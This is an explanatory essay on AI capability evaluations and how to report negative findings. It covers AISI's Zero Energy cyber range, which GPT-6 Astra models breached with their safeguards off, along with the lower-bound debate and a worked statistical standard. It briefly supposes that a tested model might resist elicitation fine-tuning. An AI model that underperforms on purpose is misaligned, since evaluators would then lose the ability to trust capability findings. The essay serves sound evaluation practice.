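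METR still judged Mythos 5 "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task, and its results fitted the existing trend. For its successor, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. As tests produce fewer informative failures, outside evaluators depend more on what developers tell them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

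### A network that was meant to hold

The UK's AI Security Institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps for five months to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Earlier simulations contained a weakness for models to find, but the designers planted none in this one. A model starts on a machine with network access but no login details. To gain control of the company's research systems, it has to obtain a scrambled copy of their administrator's password.

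AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models tested with their cyber safeguards switched off. The run counts come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), and the times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
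|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Sol had failed every time, but a prediction that its successors would also fail would have been wrong. A developer that skipped the test because of that prediction would have missed one of the year's largest increases in hacking ability.

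The three models have different weights, so the later successes don't show that Sol had a hidden ability. If anything, they strengthen the case that it lacked the ability. While every model was failing, the network might have been impossible to break into, or the scoring might have been faulty. The Astra models' successes ruled out both explanations, because those models in effect served as reference models known to have the ability. Sol could still have failed for a reason specific to its own test, such as an unsuitable prompt or too small a budget.

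The successes also came from one particular setup. Zorz lists the Institute's caveats, including that the network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders, and that the designers had turned off some of Windows' security features for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. A model's failure on a corrected version of the network would not contradict these results.

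An inability argument about hacking no longer works for these models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed Astra because the model reached critical hacking abilities during safety testing. Constantin notes that OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, a rating the Institute says its own results support. OpenAI now has to argue that its safeguards will prevent the harm the model is capable of causing.

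### Are the results only lower bounds?

Many evaluators think that developers' tests can give only lower bounds on capability. A success shows that a model can do at least that much, but a model that fails might still succeed with a better prompt, a bigger budget or next year's tools. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. There is good evidence for this view. Riegler and colleagues cite research in which the same model scored anywhere from about 20% to 80% on a set of 89 command-line tasks, depending on the harness.

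Taken literally, the view would rule out even obviously sound inability arguments. Balesni and colleagues point out that the design and training data of GPT-2, an early text-only model, show that it can't process audio. The view would also leave developers and governments with no way to use most test results. They have to release, restrict or withhold a model by some date, using the evidence they have. If no evidence could meet their standard of proof, they would have to treat a harmless model and a dangerous one alike.

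A workable standard can start from the harm that each of the two possible mistakes would do. Suppose that clearing an able model would do 100 times as much harm as needlessly restricting an unable one. The evaluator should then clear the model only if the odds that it is able are below 1 to 100. If she starts with a 0.3 probability that the model is able, a single failed test is enough to clear it only if an able model would have passed at least 97.7% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that her test is this sensitive, she would need a reference model to pass 127 independent runs in a row. If the first mistake did only ten times as much harm as the second, a sensitivity of 77% would be enough, and she could show it with the same confidence from 12 straight passes, which GPT-6.2 Astra achieved on Zero Energy.

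These figures assume that the two models face the same obstacles, and the cost ratio is a matter of judgment. But the calculation at least makes the standard explicit, so others can dispute it. This matters because the developer usually chooses the standard, runs the test and profits from a finding of inability.

Most decisions need only a limit on what people with given resources could get a model to do before the next review, and failures can support such a limit. The lower-bound view is still correct about what anyone could ever get the model to do. Decisions that can't be reversed need stronger support. METR's "best guess" that the risk is low might justify continuing to use a model inside a company, where staff can switch it off, but it would be a poor basis for publishing the weights, which nobody can take back.

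### How to word a negative finding

"Model M cannot find software vulnerabilities" is a bad way to report a failed test, partly because it omits the tools and other help M had. Riegler and colleagues built a pipeline around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters. The pipeline searched code for suspicious patterns, drew on a hand-made collection of attacks and ran the code to see whether it crashed. It found all 9 planted flaws. Without the hand-made parts, the same model found none that the researchers could confirm by a crash, although it identified the right line of code for two.

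Evaluations should count refusals and filtered requests separately from other failures. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks. In some cases, the service around the model silently dropped as many as 78.6% of requests.

It also helps to name the test a model failed instead of a whole field. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved an Elite challenge, the hardest kind in a test called FrontierCyber. That is more precise than saying that the models can't carry out elite cyberattacks, and the precision matters because the labels evidently don't match how hard the challenges are for these models. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, while Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. The Elite challenges therefore may not lie just beyond the models' limit.

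AISI reports effort along with results for The Last Ones, its older simulated attack. Its chart shows each model's average progress over 10 runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and readers can judge whether a higher token limit might have helped.

A full negative finding would name the system, the setup, the effort and the date. With invented details, it might read:

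> Between 2 and 20 November 2026, we tested version 3.1 of Model M, with its refusal training removed, on 60 tasks drawn at random from our bank of network attacks. M had a terminal, no internet access, and 10 attempts per task with up to 50 million tokens each. Three engineers spent 15 working days improving the prompts and tools, and fine-tuned M on 200 expert demonstrations of similar tasks. M attempted every task and completed none. No filter blocked any request. A reference model that we know to be capable completed 54 of the tasks in the same setup. With 95% confidence, M would complete fewer than 5% of the tasks in the bank under these conditions. We conclude that M probably lacks the ability to carry out such attacks reliably for anyone with similar resources. We have not tested larger budgets, other tools or help from a human expert. This finding expires on 20 May 2027, or earlier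 if M receives further training.

The 5% limit comes from the 60 failures, counting each task once. The word "probably" accounts for what the statistics leave out, mainly the chance that M resisted the fine-tuning. The conclusion has an expiry date because elicitation improves even when the weights stay the same. Six months is a judgment, and a cautious evaluator might choose a shorter period, because GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in tests only seven months after The Last Ones was first completed.

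If the evaluator skips the test, the wording should make clear that there was no result:

> We did not test Model N on network attacks. We expect it to fail because it scored below Model M on all four of our screening tests for related skills. We will run the full test if N exceeds M's score on any of them.
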